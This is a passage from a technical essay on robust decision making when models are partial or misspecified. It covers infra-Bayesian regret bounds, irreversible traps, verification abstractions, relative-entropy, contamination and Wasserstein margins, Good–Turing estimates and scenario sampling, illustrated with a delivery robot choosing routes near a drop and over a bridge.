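*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) turns the idea into a general theory of learning from experience. In each of T rounds, a learner chooses an action and observes an outcome, which determines a reward between 0 and 1. A model M assigns to each action a a credal set M(a) of distributions over outcomes. The environment is *consistent* with M if, after every possible history, its outcome distribution for each action a belongs to M(a). This distribution can vary within the set from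 round to round and can depend on everything the learner has done. The two-armed bandit with an interval for each arm is one such model. An action can also be a policy for a whole episode, so the framework includes planning over several steps.

The learner knows the list of models but not which of them are true. Its regret against a true model M is

T × (highest worst-case reward of any action under M) − (expected total reward)

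Low regret means that the learner does nearly as well as a maximin planner who knew M from the start. If several models are true, this holds for the one with the highest guarantee. Appel and Kosoy prove that their algorithm's regret is at most

2T × dec(ε) + α + 2Tδ, where ε = √(β/T)

α limits the total amount by which the learner's predictions overestimate rewards, β limits the total amount by which they violate a true model, and δ is the probability that either limit fails. The *fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient*, dec(ε), measures how much reward per round the learner may have to give up while some models remain within about ε of its current estimate.

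With partial models, predictions can count as perfectly accurate and still be too optimistic. Suppose a true model requires an arm's average reward to be at least 0.7. The arm's reward is 0.8, and the learner keeps predicting 0.9. The prediction counts as perfectly accurate because it is consistent with the model, yet it overestimates the reward by 0.1 every time.

Appel and Kosoy control both errors with an estimator that works like a prediction market. Each model has a bettor who profits if the model is true and the market's predictions violate it. Another, pessimistic bettor profits when rewards fall short of the predictions. The estimator sets the predictions so that the bettors' total wealth stays constant. This prevents any bettor from profiting indefinitely, which keeps both errors small.

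With 1,000 models, a million rounds and δ = 0.001, β is at most about 14.5 and α is at most about 5,400. If dec(ε) equals ε, the total regret is at most about 15,000, or 0.015 per round. With a billion models and the same coefficient, the bound would be about 0.018 per round. Adding hypotheses therefore requires little extra data, as long as they don't make the decision problem harder.

For robust Markov decision processes with repeated episodes, the method's regret grows in proportion to √T, compared with T^(2/3) for the best earlier bound. Both bounds are on regret relative to the maximin value. If the learner were instead compared with the best policy in hindsight, its regret would have to grow exponentially with episode length for some of these processes.

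### How much of this a computer can do

Appel and Kosoy don't address how long their algorithm takes to run. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, found a case where a fast learning algorithm exists. In this case, the arms and the outcomes are both points in a ball, and the reward is a linear function of the two. Each hypothesis is a set of linear equations that relate the chosen arm to the average outcome. For example, an equation might set the total output of two machines to three times the power supplied, without specifying how much each machine produces.

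The learner maintains an ellipsoid containing the combinations of arm and average outcome it considers possible. It picks an arm whose worst predicted reward is high and plays it repeatedly until the average outcome no longer fits the ellipsoid well. It then enlarges the ellipsoid and picks again. Each enlargement at least doubles a measure of the ellipsoid's size, so the number of enlargements grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, T. Regret grows as √T, apart from logarithmic factors, and no learner can improve on this rate because ordinary linear bandits are a special case. A simpler version had regret of about T^(2/3), and the AI model GPT-6 Astra found the improvement. Over a million rounds, it reduces regret from about 10,000 to about 1,000, ignoring constants.

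Small changes make the problem NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would also solve a large class of famously difficult problems. This happens if the outcomes form a simplex (the natural shape when each outcome is one item on a finite list) instead of a ball, if the arms form a general polytope, or if the equations have a slightly richer form. In these cases, finding the best worst-case action is hard even for a learner who knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example where this planning step is easy but learning is still hard.

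The fast case shows that a computer can learn efficiently without a complete model of its environment. But a model of a hospital or a power grid would be far more complicated than a few linear equations, and nobody has shown that learning with partial models that complicated is feasible.

### Guarantees that assume nothing about the sequence

An older branch of learning theory, *adversarial online learning*, makes no assumptions about where rewards come from, so an opponent may choose all of them. The learner only tries to do nearly as well as the best single action would have done on the rewards that occurred. Its shortfall is called regret. For a bandit with K arms played for T rounds, a standard algorithm called Exp3 keeps regret to about √(KT), apart from logarithmic factors.

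When there are only a few arms, this also solves the robust bandit problem, as Kosoy and Pathak note. Suppose one arm's expected reward is at least 0.4 after every possible history. Over a million rounds, always choosing that arm would give an expected total of at least 400,000, so a learner that nearly matches the best arm gets nearly that much on average. The argument requires only a lower limit on one arm's expected reward, so coverage is sufficient, and the learner never uses the models. When there are too many arms to try individually, however, the learner has to infer the value of untried arms from the ones it has tried. To do this it relies on a hypothesis about how the arms are related, and it can be misled if that hypothesis is false.

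Judging a learner by what other strategies would have earned against the opponent's actual moves can also be misleading if the opponent reacts to the learner. Suppose a learner always defects in a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent who plays tit for tat. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Over 1,000 rounds, the learner gets 1,004. Steady cooperation would have earned only 3 against the same moves, so the learner's ordinary regret is zero. But if the learner had cooperated from the start, the opponent would have cooperated too, and the learner would have earned 3,000.

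In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2012), Raman Arora, Ofer Dekel and Ambuj Tewari defined *policy regret*, which captures this loss. It compares what the learner earned with what the learner would have earned by playing one fixed action throughout, including the effect on the opponent's behaviour. In the example, policy regret is 1,996. Arora, Dekel and Tewari proved that no learner can keep policy regret low against every opponent, since an opponent might punish the learner forever for its first move. If the opponent reacts only to a fixed number of recent moves, the learner can play each action in blocks long enough to see how the opponent behaves once it has adjusted. Policy regret then grows as T^(2/3) over T rounds.

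A partial hypothesis can also describe such reactions if it includes a memory of past moves. "The opponent copies my last move" is a model with two states. If a planner believes this model, it will cooperate and expect 3 per round. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* explains Kosoy's proof that a learner can achieve low regret over classes of partial models with finitely many states. If the learner's only true hypothesis is that the opponent may do anything, the theorem guarantees just 1 per round, which the learner can get by defecting.

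### What the truth still has to satisfy

Infra-Bayesianism still assumes that the set of hypotheses contains a true one. Kosoy and Pathak state this assumption explicitly, and Appel and Kosoy argue that it is much weaker and more realistic when the hypotheses are partial. That argument is right, because a hypothesis about only the even bits can be true however complicated the odd bits are. But anyone can satisfy the assumption by including the hypothesis "anything can happen", so the important question is whether one of the informative hypotheses is true.

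*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* shows how much difference one informative hypothesis can make. The following figures illustrate its argument. An agent observes a sequence in which each 1 gives it a loss of 4 and each 0 gives it no loss. In every round, it also chooses between an action with no loss and a pointless action with a loss of 1. The environment produces a 1 at every position that isn't divisible by a square number above 1, which is about 61 per cent of positions. The agent takes the pointless action for as long as the sequence follows exactly this pattern.

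If all the agent's models consider the pattern extremely unlikely, the flaw barely affects its expected cost under any of them. A proof of low regret over those models therefore doesn't rule out the flaw, which adds to the agent's cost forever in the real environment. The flaw is ruled out if the agent must also have low regret under the partial hypothesis that positions divisible by 4 or 9 are always 0 and anything can happen at the others. Under this hypothesis, an adversary can make up to 67 per cent of the bits 1, which costs an agent without the flaw at most 2.67 per round. Against the flawed agent, the adversary can produce the exact pattern, which costs 2.43 per round for the bits and 1 for the pointless action, or 3.43 in total. The flawed agent's regret is therefore more than 0.7 per round. The hypothesis describes the real sequence only roughly, but it is true and close enough to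 be useful.

The guarantee becomes much weaker when things go better than the true hypotheses can explain. The essay gives the example of an agent that has learned only that a hot stove burns anyone who touches it. Suppose a burn adds 1 to the agent's daily loss, and the rest of the day can add up to 10. A guarantee based on this hypothesis limits the daily loss to about 10. If the rest of the day actually adds only 4, the agent could touch the stove every day, lose 5 a day and stay well within the limit. The regret bound alone doesn't rule this out, although a sensible learning algorithm wouldn't do it.

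Adding the hypothesis that the agent loses at most 4 over the rest of the day would solve the problem, because touching the stove would then produce a regret of 1 per day. One could add many such hypotheses, each with a different limit on the average loss from unexplained events, but it is hard to choose the period over which to average. If the period is fixed, losses will eventually exceed every such limit in a world where bad spells keep getting longer. If it is the agent's whole life, the agent can't test the hypothesis before it is too late to use the result.

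### Mistakes that cannot be undone

A learner finds out which hypotheses are true partly by making mistakes, and this works only if it can recover from them. In Appel and Kosoy's framework, the same model M applies in every round, so no mistake can reduce what the best action guarantees later. Kosoy's theorem about models with finitely many states requires that the agent can get from any state to any other, whatever the environment does. Both conditions exclude *traps*, which are actions with irreversible consequences.

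*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* explains why. Suppose there are two buttons. Under one hypothesis, pressing the left button first brings the highest reward forever and pressing the right one first brings nothing forever. Under the other hypothesis, the buttons are reversed. Whatever the learner's strategy, it loses at least half of the attainable reward on average under at least one hypothesis. Partial hypotheses don't help, since these two complete models are also valid infra-Bayesian hypotheses. The essay calls such traps a big open question for both theories and notes that the real world is full of them, with death the most obvious example.

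A worst-case planner can avoid a trap that its models include, but it may then never learn whether the trap is real. Suppose the agent can also press neither button and receive 0.6 per round, where the highest reward is 1. A maximin planner that treats the two hypotheses as a single set will take the guaranteed 0.6. It never finds out which button was good, and it earns 0.4 less than the highest reward in every round.

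The earlier experiment by Aryal and colleagues, in which the better arm could lose 1,000 in "risky" worlds, shows the same trade-off. When 99 per cent of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent had a catastrophe rate of 0.040, compared with 0.650 for the Bayesian agent whose prior treated such worlds as rare. A Bayesian agent with the correct prior had the same catastrophe rate and regret as the infra-Bayesian agent. Here, worst-case planning let the agent do equally well without knowing how common risky worlds were.

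The published regret figures also show how the agents behaved. They fit runs of 100 pulls in which each pull of the trapped arm has a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe and adds 9.6 to expected regret. The infra-Bayesian agent's median regret of 9.6 therefore corresponds to one such pull, and the misinformed Bayesian agent's 610 to more than 60. If an agent kept pulling the trapped arm until the first catastrophe, 63 per cent of runs would include one. This is close to the observed 65 per cent, so the Bayesian agent apparently discovered the trap mainly by setting it off.

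When 99 per cent of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent had a median regret of 39.6, against 0.4 for a well-informed Bayesian agent. This means the infra-Bayesian agent chose the worse arm about 99 times in 100, adding 0.4 to its regret each time. But it had no catastrophes in this setting, while the Bayesian agent had a catastrophe rate of 0.015. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their regret bounds still grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

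Since both agents' hypotheses included the trap, testing the effect of a missing model would require a different experiment. One could put the trap on the arm that gives rewards less often, which neither agent considers possible. The infra-Bayesian agent would see nothing unusual at first and choose that arm because it is safe under all the agent's hypotheses. If it again chose that arm 99 times in 100, it would have about a 63 per cent chance of a catastrophe. A Bayesian agent that expected safe worlds would mostly pull the other arm and would usually avoid the catastrophe.

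### Partial models in verification

Verification engineers also use partial models. They call a model *nondeterministic* if it lists what might happen next without giving probabilities, like the lists of human behaviours that Dalrymple and colleagues suggest. Like an infra-Bayesian hypothesis, such a model is true if what actually happens is always among the possibilities it allows.

A nondeterministic model can also simplify a more detailed one. The simplification is a *sound abstraction* if it allows every step the detailed model can take. Suppose a detailed model gives a pedestrian's exact position along a pavement and allows any speed up to 1.5 metres per second in either direction. A simpler model divides the pavement into one-metre cells and updates once per second. After one second, a pedestrian who started in the cell between 3 and 4 metres could be anywhere between 1.5 and 5.5 metres.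 The simpler model is therefore sound if it lets a pedestrian move up to two cells either way, but not if it allows only one.

If a verifier proves that a car avoids every position the simple model allows, the car is also safe in the detailed model. But the simple model rounds up at every step, so after ten seconds it allows positions along a stretch of 41 metres, while the detailed model allows 31 metres. A verifier using the simple model might therefore reject a safe plan. Smaller cells would reduce the difference but increase the number of cases to check.

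Soundness connects one model to another, so the guarantee still depends on the detailed model. The example assumes that no pedestrian moves faster than 1.5 metres per second, which excludes anyone who runs. Raising the limit to 10 metres per second would include runners, but the car would then have to allow for a pedestrian being anywhere in a stretch of about 200 metres after ten seconds, and on a busy street it might never be able to move. At Level 4 of Dalrymple and colleagues' scale, well-established physical laws replace the detailed model, but the only comparable limits on what people will do are so wide that they guarantee very little.

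Learners and verifiers also differ in when their partial models must be true. A learner that starts with several hypotheses can drop one when the data contradict it and fall back on a weaker one, such as one that allows pedestrians a higher top speed. Its regret bound accounts for the reward lost in doing so. A verifier issues its certificate before the system runs, and one pedestrian who moves faster than the model allows can be enough for an accident. Safety therefore requires the partial model to be true from the first step, and learning from experience can't replace the argument that it is.

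## Adding a margin of error around every model

Hardly any model of a complicated system is exactly true, so a planner could allow for some error in each of its models. It would surround every model with a *ball*, which contains all the probability distributions within a certain distance of that model, and plan for the worst case over all the balls. The guarantee would then hold as long as the true environment is close enough to one of the models to fall inside its ball. The next section discusses how to estimate that distance from data. But a larger radius helps only if the ball can include distributions that differ from the model in the ways that matter, and this depends on how distance is defined.

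Suppose a delivery robot can take one of three routes, and all its models predict with certainty that it will keep exactly to its planned line and arrive. The edge path runs 0.2 metres from a steep drop and earns 10. The inland path stays 3 metres from the drop and earns 8. The bridge route keeps the robot 3 metres from either side and earns 12. Losing the robot earns 0, the lowest possible result. In reality, the robot strays a little from its line, and on the edge path it falls 30 per cent of the time. The bridge collapses under it half the time, which no model predicts because none includes weight limits. On average, the edge path therefore earns 7, the inland path 8 and the bridge 6. A maximin planner picks the bridge, the worst of the three.

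### A criterion for people who distrust all their models

Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, developed a decision theory for people who think that none of their models is correct. They separate *structured* models, which have some scientific or other substantive basis, from *unstructured* ones, which are all the other probability distributions. The unstructured models only represent ways in which the structured ones might be wrong. If u is the result of a plan and M is the set of structured models, the plan's score is

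min over all distributions p of ( average of u under p + min over m in M of c(p, m) )

The penalty c(p, m) is zero when p equals m and positive otherwise. A distribution far from every model has a large penalty, so it lowers a plan's score only if the plan's result under that distribution is bad enough to outweigh the penalty.

Maximin planning is the special case in which every distribution outside M has an infinite penalty. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that it is the only criterion of this form that always ranks one plan above another when its average result is better under every model. They conclude that a maximin planner is averse to not knowing which model is right but neutral about the possibility that all of them are wrong.

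The most convenient penalty is λ times the relative entropy of p from m, which Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent had already used with a single model. Here the average of ln(p/m) is over outcomes drawn from p, the alternative distribution. The score then simplifies to

min over m in M of ( −λ × ln( average of e^(−u/λ) under m ) )

The planner can calculate the worst case from its own models without searching through all the alternatives. To find the worst alternative to each model, it multiplies the probability of every outcome by e^(−u/λ), which gives bad outcomes more weight, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

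Suppose the only model predicts a loss of 10 with probability 0.01 and no loss otherwise. The average result is −0.1. The score is −0.31 for λ = 5, −1.81 for λ = 2 and −5.40 for λ = 1, so a smaller λ means less trust in the model. With λ = 2, the worst alternative raises the probability of the loss from 1 per cent to 60 per cent.

If λ stays the same, adding a model can only lower the scores, as in maximin planning. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues acknowledge that this may be wrong in some cases, because someone who adds a good model might reasonably worry less about misspecification and choose a higher λ.

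### What relative entropy leaves out

An event that every model rules out still has zero probability after the planner adds the margin, however small λ is, because zero multiplied by any number is zero. The robot's models rule out every fall and collapse, so the margin doesn't lower any route's score. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues build this into their theory with an axiom that the decision maker must be indifferent between two plans if they are certain to have the same result under every model.

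A hard limit on relative entropy has the same effect. The table shows how far the probability of an event can rise under a limit of 0.1 nats (the unit of relative entropy with natural logarithms).

| Probability under the models | Highest probability the margin allows |
|---|---|
| 50% | 72% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.7% |
| 1 in a million | 1.2% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.7% |
| 0 | 0 |

Suppose an accident has a one-in-a-billion chance under the models. A budget that allows a large error about a coin toss allows the chance of this accident to be at most 0.7 per cent. If the true chance is 5 per cent because the models lack the mechanism that causes the accident, the ball doesn't contain the truth.

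The same budget is also too generous for a verifier. It allows the one-in-a-billion probability to be nearly 7 million times higher, so the verifier couldn't certify that the risk is below one in a million. Certifying that would require a budget of less than six millionths of a nat. *Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Renyi divergence* (2013) proposes bounds for rare events using a different measure that penalises large ratios between the two probabilities more heavily. *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events* (2019) reports that these bounds are generally tighter for sufficiently rare events, while relative entropy works better for typical ones. The tighter bounds still give zero probability to anything the model excludes.

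Reversing the direction of relative entropy removes this restriction. If the average of ln(m/p) is taken over outcomes drawn from the model m, a budget of 0.1 nats allows an excluded event to have a probability of up to 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 9.5 per cent. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) classifies the common measures by whether they allow excluded events to have any probability. Reversed relative entropy and *total variation*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event, allow this, while ordinary relative entropy and Pearson's chi-squared don't. But the survey also notes that researchers often restrict the measures that allow it to outcomes the original model allows, which simplifies the calculations but rules out excluded events again.

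### When the margin changes the choice

A relative-entropy margin can't change the ranking of plans if the only thing that matters is whether harm occurs. Suppose harm has a result of −1 and no harm has a result of 0. If h is the highest probability of harm that any model gives a plan, the plan's score is

−λ × ln( 1 − h + h × e^(1/λ) )

This falls steadily as h rises, so the planner prefers the plan with the lowest h for every λ, just as it would without a margin. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove a related result for bets. If one event is at least as likely as another under every model, someone who uses the criterion will be at least as willing to bet on the first event.

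With more than two possible results, the margin can change the ranking, because it penalises plans whose predicted results vary. This is easiest to see with a quadratic penalty in place of relative entropy. For large enough λ, the score under each model is the average result minus the variance divided by 2λ. Suppose one plan's result is certain to be 5, and another's is 0 or 11 with equal probability. The second plan has the higher average, 5.5, but its variance is 30.25. With λ = 10 it scores about 4, so the planner picks the first plan, which scores 5.

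A margin based on predicted variance is useful when the models predict high variance for a risky plan. When all the models make wrong predictions with low variance, the margin subtracts little or nothing from the plan's score. It can even favour such a plan over a better one whose outcome the models correctly predict to be uncertain.

### Letting a share of probability go anywhere

A *contamination* margin allows excluded events directly. Huber (1992), in *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, a reprint of a paper from 1964, looked for estimators that work well when most measurements come from a normal distribution but some are contaminated. The most robust ones lie between the mean, which one wild measurement can ruin, and the median. For a planner, the contamination ball around model m contains every distribution of the form

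(1 − ε) × m + ε × r

where r can be any distribution at all. The worst r always produces the lowest possible result, L, so the plan's worst-case value changes from W to (1 − ε)W + εL.

This formula applies the same ε to every plan, so any ε below 1 leaves their ranking by worst-case value unchanged. With ε = 0.1, the robot's bridge scores 10.8, the edge path 9 and the inland path 7.2. With ε = 0.5, the scores are 6, 5 and 4. The larger margin makes the bridge's guarantee true, since its real value is 6, but the planner still chooses the bridge.

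The ranking can change if one option is exempt from the margin. Suppose the robot can also stay at the depot and earn 5 for certain. With ε = 0.6, the three routes score 4.8, 4 and 3.2, so the robot stays there. The margin makes the planner too cautious to use any route, but doesn't identify the bridge as the dangerous one.

For a guardrail, contamination has the same effect as lowering the harm threshold. An estimated harm probability of h becomes (1 − ε)h + ε. If the limit is 5 per cent and ε is 2 per cent, the guardrail rejects any action with an original estimate above about 3.1 per cent. If ε is greater than the limit, the guardrail rejects every action. A limit of one in a million therefore works only with an ε below one in a million, which is a very strong claim about the models.

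### Contamination at every step

In planning over time, the margin can apply to each step separately. *Policy Gradient Method For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes an adversary that can change each transition arbitrarily with a small probability. With a discount factor γ, which reduces the weight of each later step, the value of a state under a single model is the highest of these sums over the available actions:

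reward + γ(1 − ε) × (expected value of the next state) + γε × (lowest value of any state)

The last term is the same for every action, so it can't affect the choice. Dropping it leaves an ordinary planning problem with the discount factor γ(1 − ε). Wang, Ho and Petrik (2022) prove in *Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee* that the two problems have the same optimal policy.

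If γ is 0.99 and ε is 0.01, the new discount factor is 0.9801. A planner's effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), so it drops from 100 steps to about 50. If ε is 0.1, it drops to about nine steps.

This does change the ranking of plans, because it reduces the value of slow rewards more than quick ones. *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* (2024) derives the same shorter horizon by assuming a failure state with a value of zero, and concludes that a shorter horizon gives more robustness. That is true for errors in the contamination ball, but the margin doesn't make the planner avoid novel plans, because a novel plan with quick rewards loses less value than a familiar plan with slow ones.

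It can also make the planner ignore harm that its model predicts correctly. Suppose a plan gains 20 immediately and causes damage worth 100 after 100 steps, and the alternative is to do nothing. With a discount factor of 0.99, the damage counts for 36.6 and the planner rejects the plan. With a factor of 0.9801, the damage counts for only 13.4 and the planner accepts the plan. The planner gives the predicted damage little weight because the adversary has so many chances to cause a disaster in the first 100 steps. The paper on constrained learning advises designers to keep the original discount factor when they set safety thresholds and test the system, which would help expose this problem.

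Contamination over time is also limited, because the adversary can move the system only to states that the model contains. If no state represents a collapsed bridge, the adversary can at worst put the robot in some other bad situation. This may be pessimistic enough, but only if the model includes a state at least as bad as a collapse.

### A margin that grows with novelty

The margin steers the planner away from unfamiliar plans only if it is larger for those plans. If ε is 0.05 for the two paths and 0.5 for the bridge, which the robot has never crossed, the edge path scores 9.5, the inland path 7.6 and the bridge 6, so the planner no longer chooses the bridge. But somebody has to decide that the bridge is ten times as uncertain as the paths, so the method needs a measure of novelty.

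*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) derives a margin of error from a trained neural network. The network turns each input into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its features. For each new case, the method gives every training case a weight between 0 and 1, based on how similar the two embeddings are. The sum of these weights, E, is the evidence about the new case. The method uses a ball based on reversed relative entropy, with a radius of ln(1/α)/E, where α is a chosen plausibility level.

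If α is 0.05 and no similar training case led to harm, the ball allows a harm probability of up to 1 per cent with evidence equivalent to 300 cases, and up to 63 per cent with evidence equivalent to three. The method is therefore more cautious where data are scarce, and it can allow for harm that doesn't appear in the nearby data, as long as that harm is one of the listed outcomes. Löhr and colleagues report that it reliably avoided catastrophic decisions in classification, under shifts in the data and in reinforcement learning, with little loss in average performance.

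A learned measure of novelty can still miss differences that matter. A network that has learned to steer by the width of the path might represent a bridge as just another wide path. There would then appear to be plenty of evidence about the bridge, so the margin would be small. Search makes this worse because it tends to favour plans whose novelty the measure underestimates. The novelty measure also has to cover the relevant features, and a designer who leaves weight limits out of the models may well leave them out of the measure too.

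### Margins based on distance

A *Wasserstein* ball contains every distribution you can produce by moving probability between the model's outcomes and others, as long as the total amount moved, multiplied by the distance it moves, stays within a set limit. An outcome that the model excludes can therefore receive some probability, but less if it is far from the predicted outcomes.

Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, used such balls because a relative-entropy ball around even a routine approximation can exclude the process it approximates. For example, an insurer may model its reserves as Brownian motion, a continuous random path that is easy to analyse. Real reserves grow steadily with premiums and drop when claims arrive. The two can behave very similarly, but their relative entropy is infinite, so no relative-entropy ball around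 the insurer's model contains the real process.

They prove that, under mild conditions, the worst-case probability of an event equals the model's probability that the outcome falls within some distance of that event. Suppose a car's model predicts that it will stop between 2 and 4 metres short of a crossing, with every distance equally likely. With a budget of 0.1 metres, the worst-case probability of reaching the crossing is about 4.9 per cent, which is the model's probability of stopping within about 2.1 metres of it.

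The robot's edge path is 0.2 metres from the drop, so a budget of 0.1 metres can move half of the path's probability over the drop, which lowers its score from 10 to 5. The inland path is 3 metres from the drop, so the same budget can move only a thirtieth of its probability over the drop.

| Margin | Edge path | Inland path | Bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 8 | 12 |
| Relative entropy, any budget | 10 | 8 | 12 |
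| Contamination, 10% | 9 | 7.2 | 10.8 |
| Contamination, 50% | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Wasserstein, 0.1 metres | 5 | 7.7 | 11.6 |
| Contamination, 5% on paths and 50% on the bridge | 9.5 | 7.6 | 6 |
| Last two margins together | 4.8 | 7.3 | 5.8 |
| True value | 7 | 8 | 6 |

The Wasserstein margin is the only one of the first five that ranks the inland path above the edge path. It penalises plans that leave little room for error, even when they are certain to succeed under every model. But it doesn't solve the bridge problem, because the distance here is between positions, and a robot on a collapsing bridge starts to fall from the middle of the roadway. A designer could choose a distance that puts a collapse close to a normal crossing, but only if they had already thought of the collapse.

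The right distance can also depend on the plan. In the Rohrs example, the neglected fast component has little effect at a feedback gain of 1 but makes the plant unstable at gains above 17. If an engineer set a Wasserstein margin from the errors at low gain, it would be far too small for a gain of 20.

Wasserstein balls contain a more varied set of distributions than relative-entropy balls, as *Sensitivity analysis of Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization problems* (2020) explains, and the worst distribution usually has no known formula. Wasserstein balls can still be practical. *Newsvendor under Ambiguity and Misspecification* (2024) applies the criterion of Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues, with a Wasserstein-type penalty, to a seller who must order stock knowing only the mean and variance of demand. The resulting order protects against a worst-case distribution that can have a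 different mean and variance.

*Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) combines distance with contamination. Its ball contains every distribution that results from moving all outcomes by up to a fixed distance and then letting a share ρ of the probability go anywhere. Suppose the planner in *When Environments Shift* (2026) needs a limit that a prediction error will exceed at most 5 per cent of the time, and ρ is 2 per cent. The planner would take the 97th percentile of past errors instead of the 95th and add an allowance for the small movements. If ρ were above 5 per cent, past errors would give no limit.

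The last margin in the table is similar, except that its share depends on the plan. It leads the planner to the best route and covers all three, but only because someone assigned the larger share to the bridge.

### When a margin is enough

Defenders of margins can reply that most errors in real models are small inaccuracies rather than missing mechanisms. A tyre may have slightly less grip than the model assumes, or demand may be a few per cent higher than in the past. Errors like these change many probabilities a little, and margins cover them well. For example, if a model predicts that a warehouse robot drops 2 per cent of packages, a relative-entropy budget of only 0.01 nats covers any true rate up to about 4.3 per cent.

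Such a margin gives a useful guarantee when the possible losses are limited. If the true distribution of a plan's results is within a total variation distance of r from one model's prediction, that model's predicted average is wrong by at most r times the range of possible results. With r = 0.01 and results between 0 and 10, the true average is therefore at least the worst-case value minus 0.1. If one possible result is a loss of a million, the same r requires subtracting about 10,000, which would be far more than most predicted gains.

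The limit r has to hold for every plan the planner might choose, including untried ones. If it does, and no model is far off about any plan, the planner's choice falls short of the best plan by at most twice the largest error, so it matters much less that a margin leaves the ranking unchanged. It is reasonable to assume such accuracy in a warehouse where the robots repeat the same few movements and engineers have measured the errors of each. The assumption is much harder to defend for a planner that searches through millions of plans, some of which rely on things that no model represents.

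## Estimating from data what the set leaves out

Choosing a margin requires an estimate of how often, or by how much, the models will be wrong. Statisticians can estimate this without a complete list of possibilities or a single correct model. They treat each past case as if it were the next one and check whether the other cases would have prepared an observer for it. This works well when the next case resembles the past ones, but a planner chooses its next case and may choose one unlike them.

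### Events seen only once

During the Second World War, Alan Turing worked on the German navy's Enigma cipher machine. Its operators picked three-letter sequences from a book and were more likely to pick some than others, such as the one at the top of a page where the binding was creased. Turing wanted to use a sample of past sequences to estimate the chance that the current one was already in the sample. His colleague I. J. Good published an analysis of Turing's method in 1953.

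The *missing mass* is the probability that the next observation will be of a kind that the sample doesn't contain. The Good–Turing estimate is the share of observations whose kind appears exactly once in the sample. These are the observations that would be new to the sample if each were removed and then observed again, so their share estimates how often the next observation will be new. Suppose the delivery robot from the previous section logs the main disturbance on each of 10,000 trips, such as a puddle, a dog or a parked van, and 120 kinds appear exactly once. The estimated chance of a new kind of disturbance on the next trip is 120/10,000, or 1.2 per cent.

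McAllester and Schapire, in *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators* (2000), proved limits on the error of this estimate. With m observations, its average error is at most 1/m. With probability at least 1 − δ,

missing mass ≤ share seen once + 4.56 × √(ln(3/δ)/m)

For the robot, with δ = 0.05, the last term adds 9.2 percentage points, so the guaranteed limit is 10.4 per cent. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) quotes a sharper limit on how far the missing mass can exceed its average. Combining it with McAllester and Schapire's limit for the share seen once reduces the added term to about 4.6 points. Reducing that term to one in a million would still take more than 20 trillion trips.

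Very rare events are a particular problem. If the only unseen kind has a probability of 1 in 100,000 and no kind appears exactly once, the estimate is zero. The absolute error is tiny, but the estimate is useless if the unseen event is a catastrophe. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme* (2014) notes that no estimator of the missing mass can have a small relative error for every distribution.

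The estimate also depends on how people sort events into kinds. If the log has only the categories "obstacle" and "weather", almost nothing will count as new. For continuous measurements, *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) replaces kinds with distance, so an observation is new if it is further than a chosen distance from every earlier one. Someone still has to choose a distance that reflects the differences that matter.

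All of this assumes that the observations and the next trip are independent draws from the same distribution. If the 10,000 trips all followed the two paths, the estimate of 1.2 per cent doesn't apply to the bridge, which collapses half the time. A planner that uses the log makes this problem worse, because it avoids the recorded dangers and so the dangers that remain in its plans are mostly unrecorded.

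### Optimising against sampled scenarios

In the *scenario approach*, the planner samples N scenarios and, among the plans that work in all of them, picks the one that is best by its objective. Calafiore and Campi (2006), in *The scenario approach to robust control design*, bounded the number of samples needed to make it unlikely that a new scenario would break the plan. As Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009) explain, the designer accepts protection against the large majority of situations instead of all of them.

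For example, an engineer might build a flood wall as high as the highest of the past 99 yearly floods. If the floods are independent and the climate doesn't change, next year's flood is as likely as any of those 99 to be the highest of the 100, so it has a 1 in 100 chance of topping the wall.

The same reasoning extends to plans with d adjustable numbers if the problem is *convex*, meaning that a blend of two acceptable plans is also acceptable and costs no more than the same blend of their costs. In a convex problem, at most d of the scenarios determine the best plan, and removing any other scenario leaves it unchanged. A new scenario can make the plan fail only if it would be among the scenarios that determine the best plan for all N + 1, so the average chance of failure is at most d/(N + 1).

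Campi and Garatti (2007), in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Robust Convex Programs*, found the best possible bound of this kind, which is exact for some problems. The chance that a fresh scenario breaks the plan is at most ε, with confidence at least 1 − β, if

sum over i from 0 to d − 1 of ( N choose i ) × ε^i × (1 − ε)^(N − i) ≤ β

With 10 decision variables, a risk of 1 per cent and a confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁶, this requires about 3,260 samples. A simpler and more cautious formula, N ≥ 2(d + ln(1/β))/ε, gives about 4,800. Raising the confidence takes relatively few extra samples, as *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) points out, because the number grows only with the logarithm of 1/β. By the simpler formula, a confidence of 1 − 10⁻¹² takes about 7,500 samples. Lowering the risk takes far more, and a limit of one in a million requires about 48 million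 samples even at a confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁶.

This bound already allows for the planner's search, because it applies to the plan the optimisation selects. A similar bound holds without convexity. If a planner tests a million plans on the same samples and picks one that never fails, about 2,750 samples are enough to limit that plan's risk of failure to 1 per cent, with the same confidence. So searching a million plans is not a serious problem in itself, as long as the tests show what each plan would really do.

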